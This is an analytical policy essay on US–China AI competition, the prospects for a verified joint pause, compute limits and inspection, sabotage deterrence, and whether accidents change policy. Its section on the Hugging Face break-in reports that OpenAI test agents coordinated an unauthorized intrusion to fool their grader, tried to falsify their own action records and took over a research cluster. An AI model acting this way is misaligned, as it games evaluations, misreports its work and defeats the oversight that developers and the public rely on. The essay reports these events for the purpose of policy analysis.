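China's government wants to lead in AI. Its 2017 national plan set the goal of making China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, puts Beijing's spending on AI and semiconductors in the tens of billions of dollars. According to the paper, the Chinese military already uses models from the company DeepSeek to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

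Some Chinese executives openly aim to build superintelligence. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said in September 2025 that this was his company's goal. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that the Communist Party commands the country's technology firms and sets their long-term direction, so Wu presumably has the party's permission to try.

But the government's own program, called AI+, is mostly about using AI. Under its 2025 plan, the government aims to have AI agents and AI-equipped devices in use across more than 70 percent of the economy and society by 2027. That is a sensible goal if it expects AI to matter as electricity did, but it would care less about widespread adoption if it expected one project to decide the future.

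China is also short of chips. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. In May 2025, according to Segal, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's AI computing clusters, measured by performance, and China had 15 percent. Beijing could still gather its chips into one enormous project, as it does in the scenario *AI 2027*, but the scenario's writers concede that it apparently hasn't. Chinese companies also still let anyone download some of their best models, which their government would probably forbid if it thought those models were about to give it a decisive advantage. Anthropic believes these companies are starting to keep their best work private. If so, the models they do release will be weaker evidence that Beijing doesn't expect such an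 advantage soon.

Chinese officials talk about the danger too. Castillo and Chan (2026) report in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* that the head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, recently called for faster work on a system to manage AI's security risks. Such statements make China look responsible without committing it to anything. But the Communist Party tolerates no rival center of power, so it has an obvious reason to worry about AI systems it can't control.

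In September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distill American models. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless and said many AI companies use distillation. If the accusation is true, Chinese companies badly want to keep up, but they would want that for commercial reasons alone.

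The public evidence therefore suggests that China's government is more likely trying to keep pace with the United States and use AI everywhere than racing to build superintelligence. China could have a secret project, but it would have to take a large share of the country's scarce chips from companies that are already complaining about the shortage.

### How far behind China is

Even if Beijing isn't racing, a Chinese company could reach superintelligence first if every American company stopped for long enough. How long that would take depends partly on the current gap between American and Chinese companies.

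In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, dated December 3, 2026, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated that the best model anyone can download, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. He used scores from Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. The gap varies by subject. In October, the research group Epoch AI found that downloadable models were six to seven months behind at hacking.

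Both figures leave out China's closed models and any models that companies haven't released, including stronger ones that American companies use internally, so neither quite measures the gap between the two countries. Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead is compatible with both figures because it is an upper limit.

If the United States paused with a three-month lead, China could take longer than three months to pull ahead, because following is easier than leading. A follower can distill the leader's models and knows which approaches work, but once it draws level, it has to find its own way, and China would have to do so with fewer chips. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues guess that the nearest Chinese company would catch up around six months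 after the United States paused alone. Anthropic has put off pretraining its next models by six weeks, which is shorter than either period, but the extra year or two that Amodei wants for safety research is longer than both.

### Whether a bigger lead would help

Anthropic argued in May that the United States should widen its lead over China. It thinks that tighter controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation could "lock in a 12-24 month lead" by 2028. On safety, it argues that close competition makes companies rush their releases and governments hesitate to regulate, and that China is more likely to negotiate seriously with a country that is well ahead. It also thinks Chinese developers are less careful. Only 3 of 13 top Chinese AI companies had published any safety evaluations as of 2025, and in a US government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests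 when the testers used a common trick, compared with 8 percent for American models.

The policy relies mostly on export controls, which since 2022 have limited sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. The controls seem to hurt Chinese AI companies. Their executives name the shortage of chips as a main obstacle, and one called the effect of getting American chips "huge, really huge". Yet after four years of controls the measured gap is still only a few months, which Anthropic blames on smuggling, rented data centers abroad and distillation. The US government has also wavered on the controls. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China one of its better chips in return for a quarter of the revenue, and in November 2026 his administration tightened the limits again.

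The 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic wants would require a drastic change. Suppose China is three months behind at the end of 2026. To be 12 months behind at the end of 2028, it would have to make only 15 months' worth of American progress in those two years, which is about 63 percent of American speed. To be 24 months behind, it would have to make only three months' worth, or about 13 percent. A 12-month lead might be achievable, but a 24-month lead would require China's progress almost to stop.

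Seeking such a lead could also make the race worse. Beijing first responded to Amodei's September essay by saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the governance of AI. The *Global Times*, a state newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Castillo and Chan quote Lizzi Lee, a China analyst at the Asia Society, who asks what cooperation on safety would even look like if the United States also cuts off China's access to computing power. To China, a proposal that both countries slow down while the United States keeps its lead looks much like a request to accept losing the race.

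The model by Armstrong and colleagues is consistent with both arguments. The leader's safety level in the model is its lead divided by enmity, so a bigger lead makes the leader safer if enmity stays the same. If the effort to get ahead raises enmity in the same proportion, the leader is no safer. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in holding back its Chinese competitors, which is a reason to want the argument from someone else, though it doesn't make Anthropic wrong.

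Anthropic's position also contains a tension. The company writes that calling the competition a race wrongly implies a finish line, after which one side has won for good. If there is no finish line, falling a few months behind isn't a disaster, and fear of China is a weaker reason not to pause.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Xi's state visit to Washington in September gave the two governments their best opportunity so far to discuss limits. It came less than two weeks after the heads of the leading companies had called for a slowdown. The two sides agreed on two things concerning AI, which The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists:

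- **A dialogue** in which officials exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November.
- **A hotline**, or "bilateral communication channel", for AI incidents.

*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some analysts valued the working groups because they could stop problems from escalating. The governments also didn't agree on what to call the subject. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that both leaders had accepted the term "super intelligence". The Chinese text, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares with the American one, uses "AI" throughout.

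A hotline would be valuable if, say, a swarm of escaped agents began attacking Chinese banks from American servers, because China might otherwise take the attack for an act of war. But it works only if a government is willing to admit that something has gone wrong, and by then the failure has already happened. The announced terms, which count as level 0 on the scale of restraint, contain no limit on training and no inspections. The company heads had asked for a slowdown, and Representative Khanna had asked for basic inspections.

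Two months later the leaders met again in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said beforehand that he expected the two countries to share their methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the meeting Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The United States had tightened its chip controls three days earlier. Bessent also said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That could prevent a terrible accident, but it doesn't limit how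 capable AI becomes.

In Shenzhen, Trump was publicly more reluctant than Xi to coordinate on AI safety. Xi said that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's security risks and keep it "always" under human control, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) contrasts this with Trump's statement to the same gathering that the United States opposed global rules that could control the technology. Xi hasn't offered to limit Chinese training either. But the usual American argument is that Washington would slow down if Beijing did, and Washington hasn't publicly tested that by making an offer.

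### Amodei's odds

On December 6 Amodei posted a short statement on X about a joint pause, quoted at length in International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026). He wrote that neither Anthropic nor the American industry should pause alone, but that if a pause were truly global and verifiable and included China, "then yes, we should do it". He put the chances of such a pause at "very low", and the chances of keeping it in place for long even lower, "but we should try". He gave no number. The nearest estimate is the AI Futures Project's 5 to 20 percent for something like Plan A, which would slow development over a decade rather than stop it.

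Six days earlier, Amodei had called pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". The two statements are consistent if he finds a pause undesirable mainly because authoritarian countries would ignore it. If so, he cares a great deal about verification and would prefer joint restraint to winning the race.

He thinks a general slowdown is more realistic, and he expects it to have four causes. Democracies would regulate their own companies. Export controls, better security and less distillation would slow China enough for democracies to do this without falling behind. The two governments would negotiate a few narrow limits, such as bans on the most horrific military uses of AI. And China would slow itself down a bit, because the Communist Party sees AI as a political threat, as it once saw its own technology industry. In 2020 and 2021, Beijing blocked a giant stock market listing and fined or restructured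 several of China's largest internet companies, at great expense to their investors. A government that did that could restrain its AI developers faster than Washington could restrain American ones.

Asked about Amodei's post on December 8, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning neither accepted nor rejected a pause. She called for "genuine multilateralism" and measures to keep AI from getting out of control, according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026). The tone was friendlier than in September, when the ministry was asked about an essay calling for more chip controls.

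### How a deal would work

The most complete draft of an agreement comes from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers think that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would probably kill everyone. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops progress towards superintelligence until it can be made safe, which could take decades. A deal between only those two countries would be level 4. The draft aims for level 5, with every other country joining too, because otherwise the next country would catch up, probably within a couple of years.

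The draft limits the amount of computation that goes into training a model, counted in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations:

| Size of the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | Free, with no approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval, and inspectors monitor it |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |

These limits are so strict that nobody could again train even DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much computation is dangerous and a limit that is too high could be fatal. People could still use existing models.

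Checking compliance is feasible mainly because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialized chips. It would go roughly like this:

1. **Find the chips.** Each government declares its chips, and the others compare the declaration with sales records, satellite pictures, electricity use, intelligence reports and tips from whistleblowers. If something doesn't add up, they can demand an inspection.
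2. **Gather them.** Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside a monitored site. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025.
3. **Track new ones.** Only a few companies can make advanced chips, so inspectors can count them as they leave the factory.
4. **Watch what they do.** Inspectors with continuing physical access check whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones.
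5. **Restrict research.** Members ban research that would make AI training much more efficient or make cheating harder to detect.

The limit is 16 chips because that is enough for a hobbyist or a university laboratory to do useful work without inspection, but too few for a cheat to reach the upper threshold quickly. An H100 running at half its top speed does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them would take roughly a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one.

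### What could be hidden

A larger secret site with a thousand H100s is more worrying. The chips would cost about $31 million and use roughly as much electricity as a thousand American homes. They would fit in an ordinary warehouse that no satellite could pick out, and they would pass the upper threshold in 12 days. But a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, closer to what frontier companies do, would take the same site 32 years. Finishing it in four months would take about 100,000 chips and as much power as a small city uses. So inspectors would probably miss small violations but catch the large ones, which used to matter most.

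A limit on the size of training runs weakens over time because better methods let a small run do the work of a large one. If efficiency tripled every year, then after three years a run just under the limit would match one that originally needed 27 times as much computing power. The draft therefore restricts research, which is the hardest part to check because ideas are easy to hide. Inspectors can interview scientists and notice when well-known ones stop publishing, but they can't count ideas as they would manufactured goods.

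The tools are at different stages of readiness:

| Tool | Ready now? | What could get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and electricity data | Yes | Small sites, or chips inside a building with another purpose |
| Sales and factory records | Partly | Smuggled chips, and chips made in China for Chinese buyers |
| Inspectors on site | Yes, if both governments let them in | Sites that nobody has declared or found |
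| Checks built into the chips | No, not in a form that a hostile owner couldn't disable | Older chips without them |
| Monitoring of research | Barely | A few people working quietly |

Export controls keep China's supply of chips small, which makes a secret project harder. But they also give Chinese buyers a reason to smuggle chips and hide them, and inspectors would later have to find those hidden chips. The United States could offer to sell China more chips in return for letting inspectors see how it uses them, but this would mean giving up some of the lead that the controls protect.

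Telling training apart from ordinary use is also getting harder. Most of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into the model's practice attempts, which look much like ordinary customer use. Inspectors with enough access to be certain which is happening might also see trade secrets or military work. Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement they propose risks leaking sensitive information and would require the United States to give up its lead.

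The drafters thought in late 2025 that their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but that advances in AI could undermine it. One such advance has since happened. The agreement is meant to take effect before AI can automate AI research, and METR now credits AI with nearly doubling the speed of progress at Anthropic. If existing models can already do much of the research, an agreement that lets them keep running has to restrict what people use them for.

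The two governments could declare their largest data centers and exchange visits with the tools they have today, so no technical obstacle explains why they haven't started. Scher and colleagues say political will is missing.

### Deterrence by sabotage

The two countries may not need to trust each other to hold back. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, argued that fear of sabotage could deter both. If one state sought dominance through superintelligence, its rivals would see a threat to their survival and disrupt the project before it succeeded, with anything from covert cyberattacks to open attacks on data centers. Each state would know this and so wouldn't try. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction,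 and thought the great powers were already in it.

The threat of sabotage works only if the rival can notice the project in time, can set it back seriously, and is willing to accept retaliation. The state building the project must believe all of this, and must also believe that the rival will leave it alone if it holds back. Suppose a rival has a 70 percent chance of noticing the project, a 60 percent chance of doing serious damage if it tries, and a 50 percent chance of being willing to try. The project then faces a 21 percent chance of serious sabotage. A leader who thinks success would bring control of the future might well accept that risk.

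Detecting a rival's progress may be the weakest part of deterrence. A nuclear missile launch is unmistakable, but better training methods can make a model much more capable while its data center looks the same from outside. If AI improves itself quickly, a government could have only a few weeks between a worrying report and a finished superintelligence to decide whether to attack a nuclear power. It would also have to strike first, on uncertain evidence, whereas under mutual assured destruction a country threatens only to retaliate after an attack.

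Sabotage also tends to delay a project rather than end it. The developer may have copies of its model and chips at other sites, and an attack would convince its government that the work is important. Katzke and Futerman, like Hendrycks and his coauthors, expect a frightened rival to attack. Hendrycks and his coauthors expect the prospect of an attack to deter a race, but Katzke and Futerman don't, and they list war among the dangers of racing.

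A more basic limitation is that the threat is meant mainly to deter one country from getting ahead. If the United States and China stayed three months apart until they reached superintelligence, neither might ever look close enough to dominance to provoke an attack, and both could build misaligned systems. Hendrycks and his coauthors do expect a state to act if it thinks a rival is about to lose control of its AI. But that state would have to judge from outside whether the rival's model is misaligned, and even OpenAI didn't know what its own agents would do.

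The theory also conflicts with Anthropic's policy, which favors locking in a lead of 12 to 24 months. Sabotage is supposed to prevent such a lead, so trying to lock one in is dangerous if deterrence works. The lead is achievable only if deterrence fails.

So far there is little sign that fear of sabotage affects the American side. When Trump and Vance explain why they won't slow down, they talk about losing to China, not about China attacking the United States for winning. If officials started taking the threat seriously, they might hold back, which would count as restraint because they would be choosing it. They might instead spread out their data centers, harden them and keep their progress secret. They would lose less that way than by slowing down, and any later agreement would be much harder to verify.

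## Whether accidents and public alarm change the course

Treaties and deterrence both require governments to act before the harm happens. Many people who expect a race think governments rarely do that and usually regulate only after people have died. They think only a warning shot, such as a serious accident short of catastrophe, could make governments slow down.

*Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, predicts instead that governments will dismiss an accident or learn the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to create a plague, for example, AI companies could argue that they had to hurry to build an AI that defends against plagues.

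Shocks have started races before. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, it frightened Americans, who realized that Soviet rockets might soon carry nuclear warheads. Within ten months the United States had created NASA. So an accident that frightens the people in charge of AI will slow them down only if it also convinces them that slowing down is safer than speeding up. The best test of this so far is the break-in at Hugging Face.

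### What OpenAI's agents did

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told a Senate subcommittee that the company launched about 10,000 agents. OpenAI had intended them to work separately, but about 1,200 began exchanging messages, and about 700 took part in attacking Hugging Face (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

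According to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research found that the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how to fool the automated grader of their test. Outsiders had first thought the agents wanted to steal the answers. The agents could already produce the answers by cheating, but they expected the grader to check how they had found them. Some also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. The grader never checked their methods, so the agents gained nothing. Some agents refused to join in, but none warned a human.

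Amodei conceded that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that the agents reached five customer datasets, internal credentials and some of Hugging Face's code, but that the company found no unauthorized change in the software it shipped.

It was more alarming that OpenAI didn't know its own agents had done it. In late May, an internal team had noticed agents getting onto the internet without permission, but the people who handled a related security problem in July didn't understand how serious this was. On July 17, after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI asked it, as a worried customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible.

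The main events were:

- **July 11–13:** The attack reaches its peak.
- **July 16:** Hugging Face discloses a break-in.
- **July 21:** OpenAI admits that its agents did it.
- **August 26:** OpenAI publishes its findings, and METR and Redwood publish theirs.
- **September 10:** Axios reports that Senator Hawley is investigating OpenAI.
- **September 12:** Amodei calls for a slowdown.
- **September 29:** Six companies sign the White House accord, and a nonprofit sues OpenAI over the break-in.
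- **September 30:** Hawley's subcommittee holds its hearing. Altman declines to testify.
- **December 3:** Trump's task force and the companies set deadlines for carrying out the accord.

OpenAI gave the outside investigators about 1,300 records of what agents had done and thought, but asked them to examine only July 7 to 13. They therefore didn't study the following week, when agents gained control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expects that within six months agents will probably be able to maintain a hidden presence inside an AI company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the incident a "warning shot" for the world.

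### What the break-in changed

The clearest effect was that OpenAI paused training and tightened security, though it would probably have added some of the safeguards anyway because of its Astra model's abilities.

The break-in also got the Senate's attention. A Republican chairman opened an investigation, senators from both parties demanded information, and the subcommittee called its hearing "Rogue AI". Probably none of this would have happened in September without the break-in.

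The companies' call for a slowdown had several causes. The break-in was one of Amodei's two reasons. He and OpenAI's chief scientist had signed the employees' letter in July, before METR published its findings. Martin attributes the wider alarm to the break-in, an Anthropic report on users who had tried to get help with research relevant to bioweapons, and the cumulative effect of years of warnings.

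The break-in seems to have changed the federal government's approach least. Trump had signed his order on advanced AI more than a month earlier, and Atlantic Council analysts were examining it on June 3. In August officials finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but the White House still hadn't released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September. The break-in probably explains why the White House accord covers hacking by the companies' own models, but it didn't lead the administration to make anything compulsory.

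The deadlines set in December give companies until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). This is a small step forward because it makes it easier to see which companies have kept the promise, but it doesn't raise the federal response above level 0.

### Why some accidents change the law

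Four features do much to determine whether an accident leads to new limits:

- **Visible victims.** People respond to harm they can see or imagine happening to them. A 2015 cyberattack cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours but made little impression outside the security community, as *Warning shots for AI existential risk* points out.
- **A clear cause.** If experts disagree about what happened, anyone who dislikes the proposed rules can ask for more research.
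- **A ready remedy.** Legislators have little time after a disaster, so they tend to use a proposal that already exists.
- **No rival who gains.** A government will hesitate to restrict an industry if it thinks a competitor abroad will take over the business.

Four cases are too few to give a base rate, but they show how the features work together.

| Event | Visible victims | Clear cause | Ready remedy | No rival who gains | What followed within two years |
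|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Companies had to show that new drugs were safe before selling them |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Compulsory security rules for pipelines |
| Covid, 2020 | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | No global ban on the riskiest virus research |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | No | Mostly | Partly | No | Voluntary commitments so far |

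An American company made a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide with a poisonous solvent, and it killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The government had so little power over unsafe drugs that it seized the medicine for mislabeling, because an "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol. Congress had been arguing about a stronger drug law since 1933 and passed one about eight months after the deaths.

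The Colonial Pipeline attack is a closer comparison because it was also a computer break-in. Criminals locked the company's billing systems and demanded a ransom. The company shut down a pipeline that supplied much of the southeastern United States, and drivers lined up for fuel. Within three weeks the government issued its first mandatory cybersecurity rules for pipelines, and the next year Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious attacks. These rules improved security without restricting the technology the attackers used, so even an AI accident that changes the law might not slow AI down.

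Covid killed far more people, but scientists still disagree about whether it came from a laboratory. *Will there be warning shots?* argues that even a small chance of a laboratory leak should have been enough to ban research that makes viruses deadlier or more contagious. A ban would have caused little disruption, because few researchers do such work. But in August 2025 they were still largely free to do it in most of the world, though the US government was moving to stop funding it.

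The Hugging Face break-in had no victims whom most voters would recognize. OpenAI admitted responsibility, so the immediate cause was clear, but people can still disagree about what the break-in means. OpenAI found that giving its models the instructions and controls it uses in ChatGPT could make them over 100 times less likely to break into computer systems during the same kind of test. This supports people who blame poor precautions rather than AI in general. But METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A long list of incidents makes it harder to blame one company, but it may also get people used to them.

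The easiest remedy was better monitoring. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. At the hearing, Hawley favored making companies pay for any damage their AI does. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, suggested strict liability when agents kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure, meaning the company would pay even if it hadn't been careless. Either rule would give companies a reason to be careful without limiting how capable their models become. Amodei didn't publish his principles for a law on pacing until November 30, two months after the hearing.

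Competition with China made the response even harder. Senator Joni Ernst said at the hearing that China wouldn't pause if the United States did. Senator Ruben Gallego asked in reply whether a government that restricts the internet so severely would let rogue agents operate unchecked. An accident in China, or one that hurt both countries, would make his argument much stronger.

### When officials rehearse a disaster

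In tabletop exercises, officials and experts practice for crises that haven't happened. RAND ran one called "Robot Insurgency" four times. Players acted as the National Security Council's principals committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis, and had to recommend a response to a cyberattack by AI that nobody controlled. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that one key need was to work out who or what was responsible.

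The right response to a disaster depends on who caused it. If China launched an attack, officials have a reason to strengthen their own AI, but if an American company lost control of its agents, they have a reason to shut down its systems. A government that guesses wrong could speed up the technology that caused the disaster or threaten a country that had nothing to do with it. In the real case, OpenAI took four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in to recognize that its own agents were responsible, and a delay that long could be very dangerous during a blackout.

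*Responding to the Unknown*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes another exercise, which began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company. Signs of foreign interference appeared later. This combination is realistic, and it makes restraint harder because people who blame a foreign government can point to real evidence.

RAND Europe and its partners have also run exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members, as Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*. These exercises probably help officials respond faster. But they provide little evidence about whether officials would restrain AI for years, because the players don't have to face investors, voters or the Chinese government afterwards.

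### What the public wants

Americans were wary of superintelligence before the break-in. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing it until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. More than 100,000 people have signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

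The institute also polled 2,000 American adults that autumn, and 64 percent said superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5 percent supported fast, unregulated development. The institute campaigns for limits, and few people will object to waiting for proof of safety when they aren't told what they would give up by waiting.

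More recent polls ask about AI in general. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a survey of 2,140 American adults from September 24 to 28, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64 percent said too fast and 8 percent too slowly |
| The same question, by party | 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said too fast |
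| Do you approve of how Trump is handling AI? | 31 percent approved |
| Which party would handle AI better? | 23 percent said the Democrats, 21 percent the Republicans and 39 percent neither |

The two 64 percent figures come from different questions, so they don't show whether the break-in changed anyone's mind. A CBS News poll, also from September and published as *Will AI harm humans?*, found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. People can hold that view and still support banning superintelligence, because they can want better medical AI without wanting a machine that outthinks everybody.

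*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China, which is Trump's main argument for speed.

But people can tell a pollster that an issue is very important and then vote on another, such as the price of groceries. A better measure of how much they care would be how many name AI when asked for the country's biggest problem, or would abandon their party over it. AI was a major issue in the midterms, but voters had several worries about it, including jobs and data centers. As many wanted the government to protect workers as wanted it to keep AI under control. A politician could satisfy many of them without slowing the development of superintelligence. Neither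 party has a clear advantage on AI, so neither has yet found that supporting restraint wins elections.

Public opinion therefore makes limits on AI possible without making them likely. A president who wanted to restrain AI would find plenty of support, including among Republicans, but one who didn't could probably ignore the polls until opponents started winning seats on the issue.

### An accident of the right size

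Skeptics of AI risk may need a great deal of evidence to change their minds. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* describes a study by the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who brought together people who disagreed about AI risk. Discovering an AI that could copy itself and avoid being shut down would do the most to bring their views closer. Even then, the skeptics would raise their estimate of the chance of doom only from 0.1 to 1 percent. A leader who accepted the 1 percent estimate but saw a 20 percent chance of losing to China might still race.

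An accident would be most persuasive if an AI that nobody was misusing caused harm ordinary people could see, such as shutting down hospitals in several states. Investigators would need to establish the cause within days, from records they could trust. It would help if models from more than one company had behaved the same way, so that nobody could blame a single careless developer, and if China had suffered too. Forecasters could then judge whether the accident had changed the course of AI development by checking whether the government limited training or the use of AI to improve AI. If it only banned a product or ordered better security, it would be treating AI much as it treated pipelines.

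Some people think governments won't need a catastrophe to take the risk seriously. *Warning shots*, an August 2026 essay in the newsletter The Real AI, argues that politicians could wait for most past disasters to happen before acting because their own lives weren't at risk. A rogue superintelligence could kill them too, so once they understand this they should take it as seriously as the threat of war. The essay's best example is nuclear weapons, whose power governments recognized before anyone had detonated one. But the American government responded by building them as fast as it could, so understanding a danger can also lead to a race if leaders fear a rival more.

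There are good reasons to expect more accidents before a catastrophe. *Preparing for a warning shot* points out that AI is very good at some tasks and poor at others, so a model may overestimate its abilities and fail in public. A model that expects its developers to change its aims might also act before it is strong enough to succeed.

But AI may improve so quickly that no accident serious enough to change policy happens before one too large to recover from. Amodei estimated in September that a far more destructive break-in might come only six to twelve months after the one in July. More capable agents may also hide their failures better. The agents in July were trying to fool an automated grader, and most of their attempts to edit their records failed. If later agents succeed in deceiving people, there will be fewer warnings as the danger grows.

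Governments take time to act even on a useful warning. Congress needed about eight months to pass the 1938 drug law, although it had been debating one for years and no foreign rival stood to gain. If Cotra is right that agents could soon hide inside an AI company, eight months might be too long. Governments would have a better chance of acting in time if they wrote the rules, trained the inspectors and talked to China before an accident. If they start making those preparations, a forecaster should raise the odds that a warning shot leads to restraint.

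## What governments did with earlier dangerous technologies

Governments have faced similar choices before, when experts warned them about a technology that had not yet hurt anyone. These cases show how leaders have weighed expert warnings against their fear of a rival. They can't settle whether governments will race to build superintelligence, because there are few comparable cases, people mostly remember the dramatic ones, and no earlier technology could act on its own. The closest parallel is the American decision to develop the hydrogen bomb.

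### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

An atomic bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super, uses an atomic bomb to fuse light atoms. Its main fuel is cheap, so designers can make it almost as powerful as they like. American scientists had been working slowly on the idea since 1942. On August 29, 1949, the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, years earlier than most American officials had expected. Several physicists and senators then called for a crash program to build the Super before the Soviet Union did.

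The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the American nuclear program, asked its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), what to do. The committee's chairman, J. Robert Oppenheimer, had directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, and its members included the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi. Eight of the nine members met at the end of October, and all eight opposed a crash program.

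They opposed the Super because it would release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as an atomic bomb, so using it would mean killing vast numbers of civilians. They also worried that radioactivity from even a few explosions could affect the whole world. They opposed it even though they thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing one within five years, and they still recommended more work on atomic bombs for the battlefield.

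They also doubted that the Super would add much to American strength. Lee DuBridge, a committee member, calculated that a bomb with 1,000 times the energy would destroy only about 100 times the area, because the area destroyed grows with the two-thirds power of energy. He thought that roughly 30 atomic bombs could do the same job against any realistic target.

The committee didn't think the possibility of a Soviet Super justified building an American one. It argued that an American program wouldn't deter a Soviet one, and that the United States could retaliate for an attack with a Soviet Super by using its large stock of atomic bombs. Six members wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally. Fermi and Rabi wanted the United States to invite other countries to make the same pledge. They thought it could probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge, even without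 inspectors.

### The case for building it

The committee's advice persuaded three of the five atomic energy commissioners. In the Atomic Energy Commission's *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949), a memorandum to President Truman, Commissioner Gordon Dean objected that renouncing the weapon could give the Soviet Union a monopoly. He wanted to approach Moscow in secret about international controls and to build the bomb if that failed.

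The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) called it "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the hydrogen bomb if the United States did not. They added that American restraint wouldn't stop anyone else from developing it, and that military considerations decisively outweighed the moral objections. Yet *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) reports that in November the official who linked the military to the Atomic Energy Commission admitted that analysts still hadn't thought deeply about how to use the bomb.

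The case against the hydrogen bomb had weaknesses too. Galison and Bernstein point out that its opponents never explained why they had supported slow work on the bomb since 1947 and turned against it only when others wanted to go faster. Nine days before he signed the advice against building it, Oppenheimer had written that it would be "folly" to oppose exploring the weapon. He seems to have changed his mind largely because of James Conant, the president of Harvard, who opposed the bomb on moral grounds. Oppenheimer's earlier view made it easier for the bomb's supporters to dismiss the advice as a moral judgment by people with no special authority on morals.

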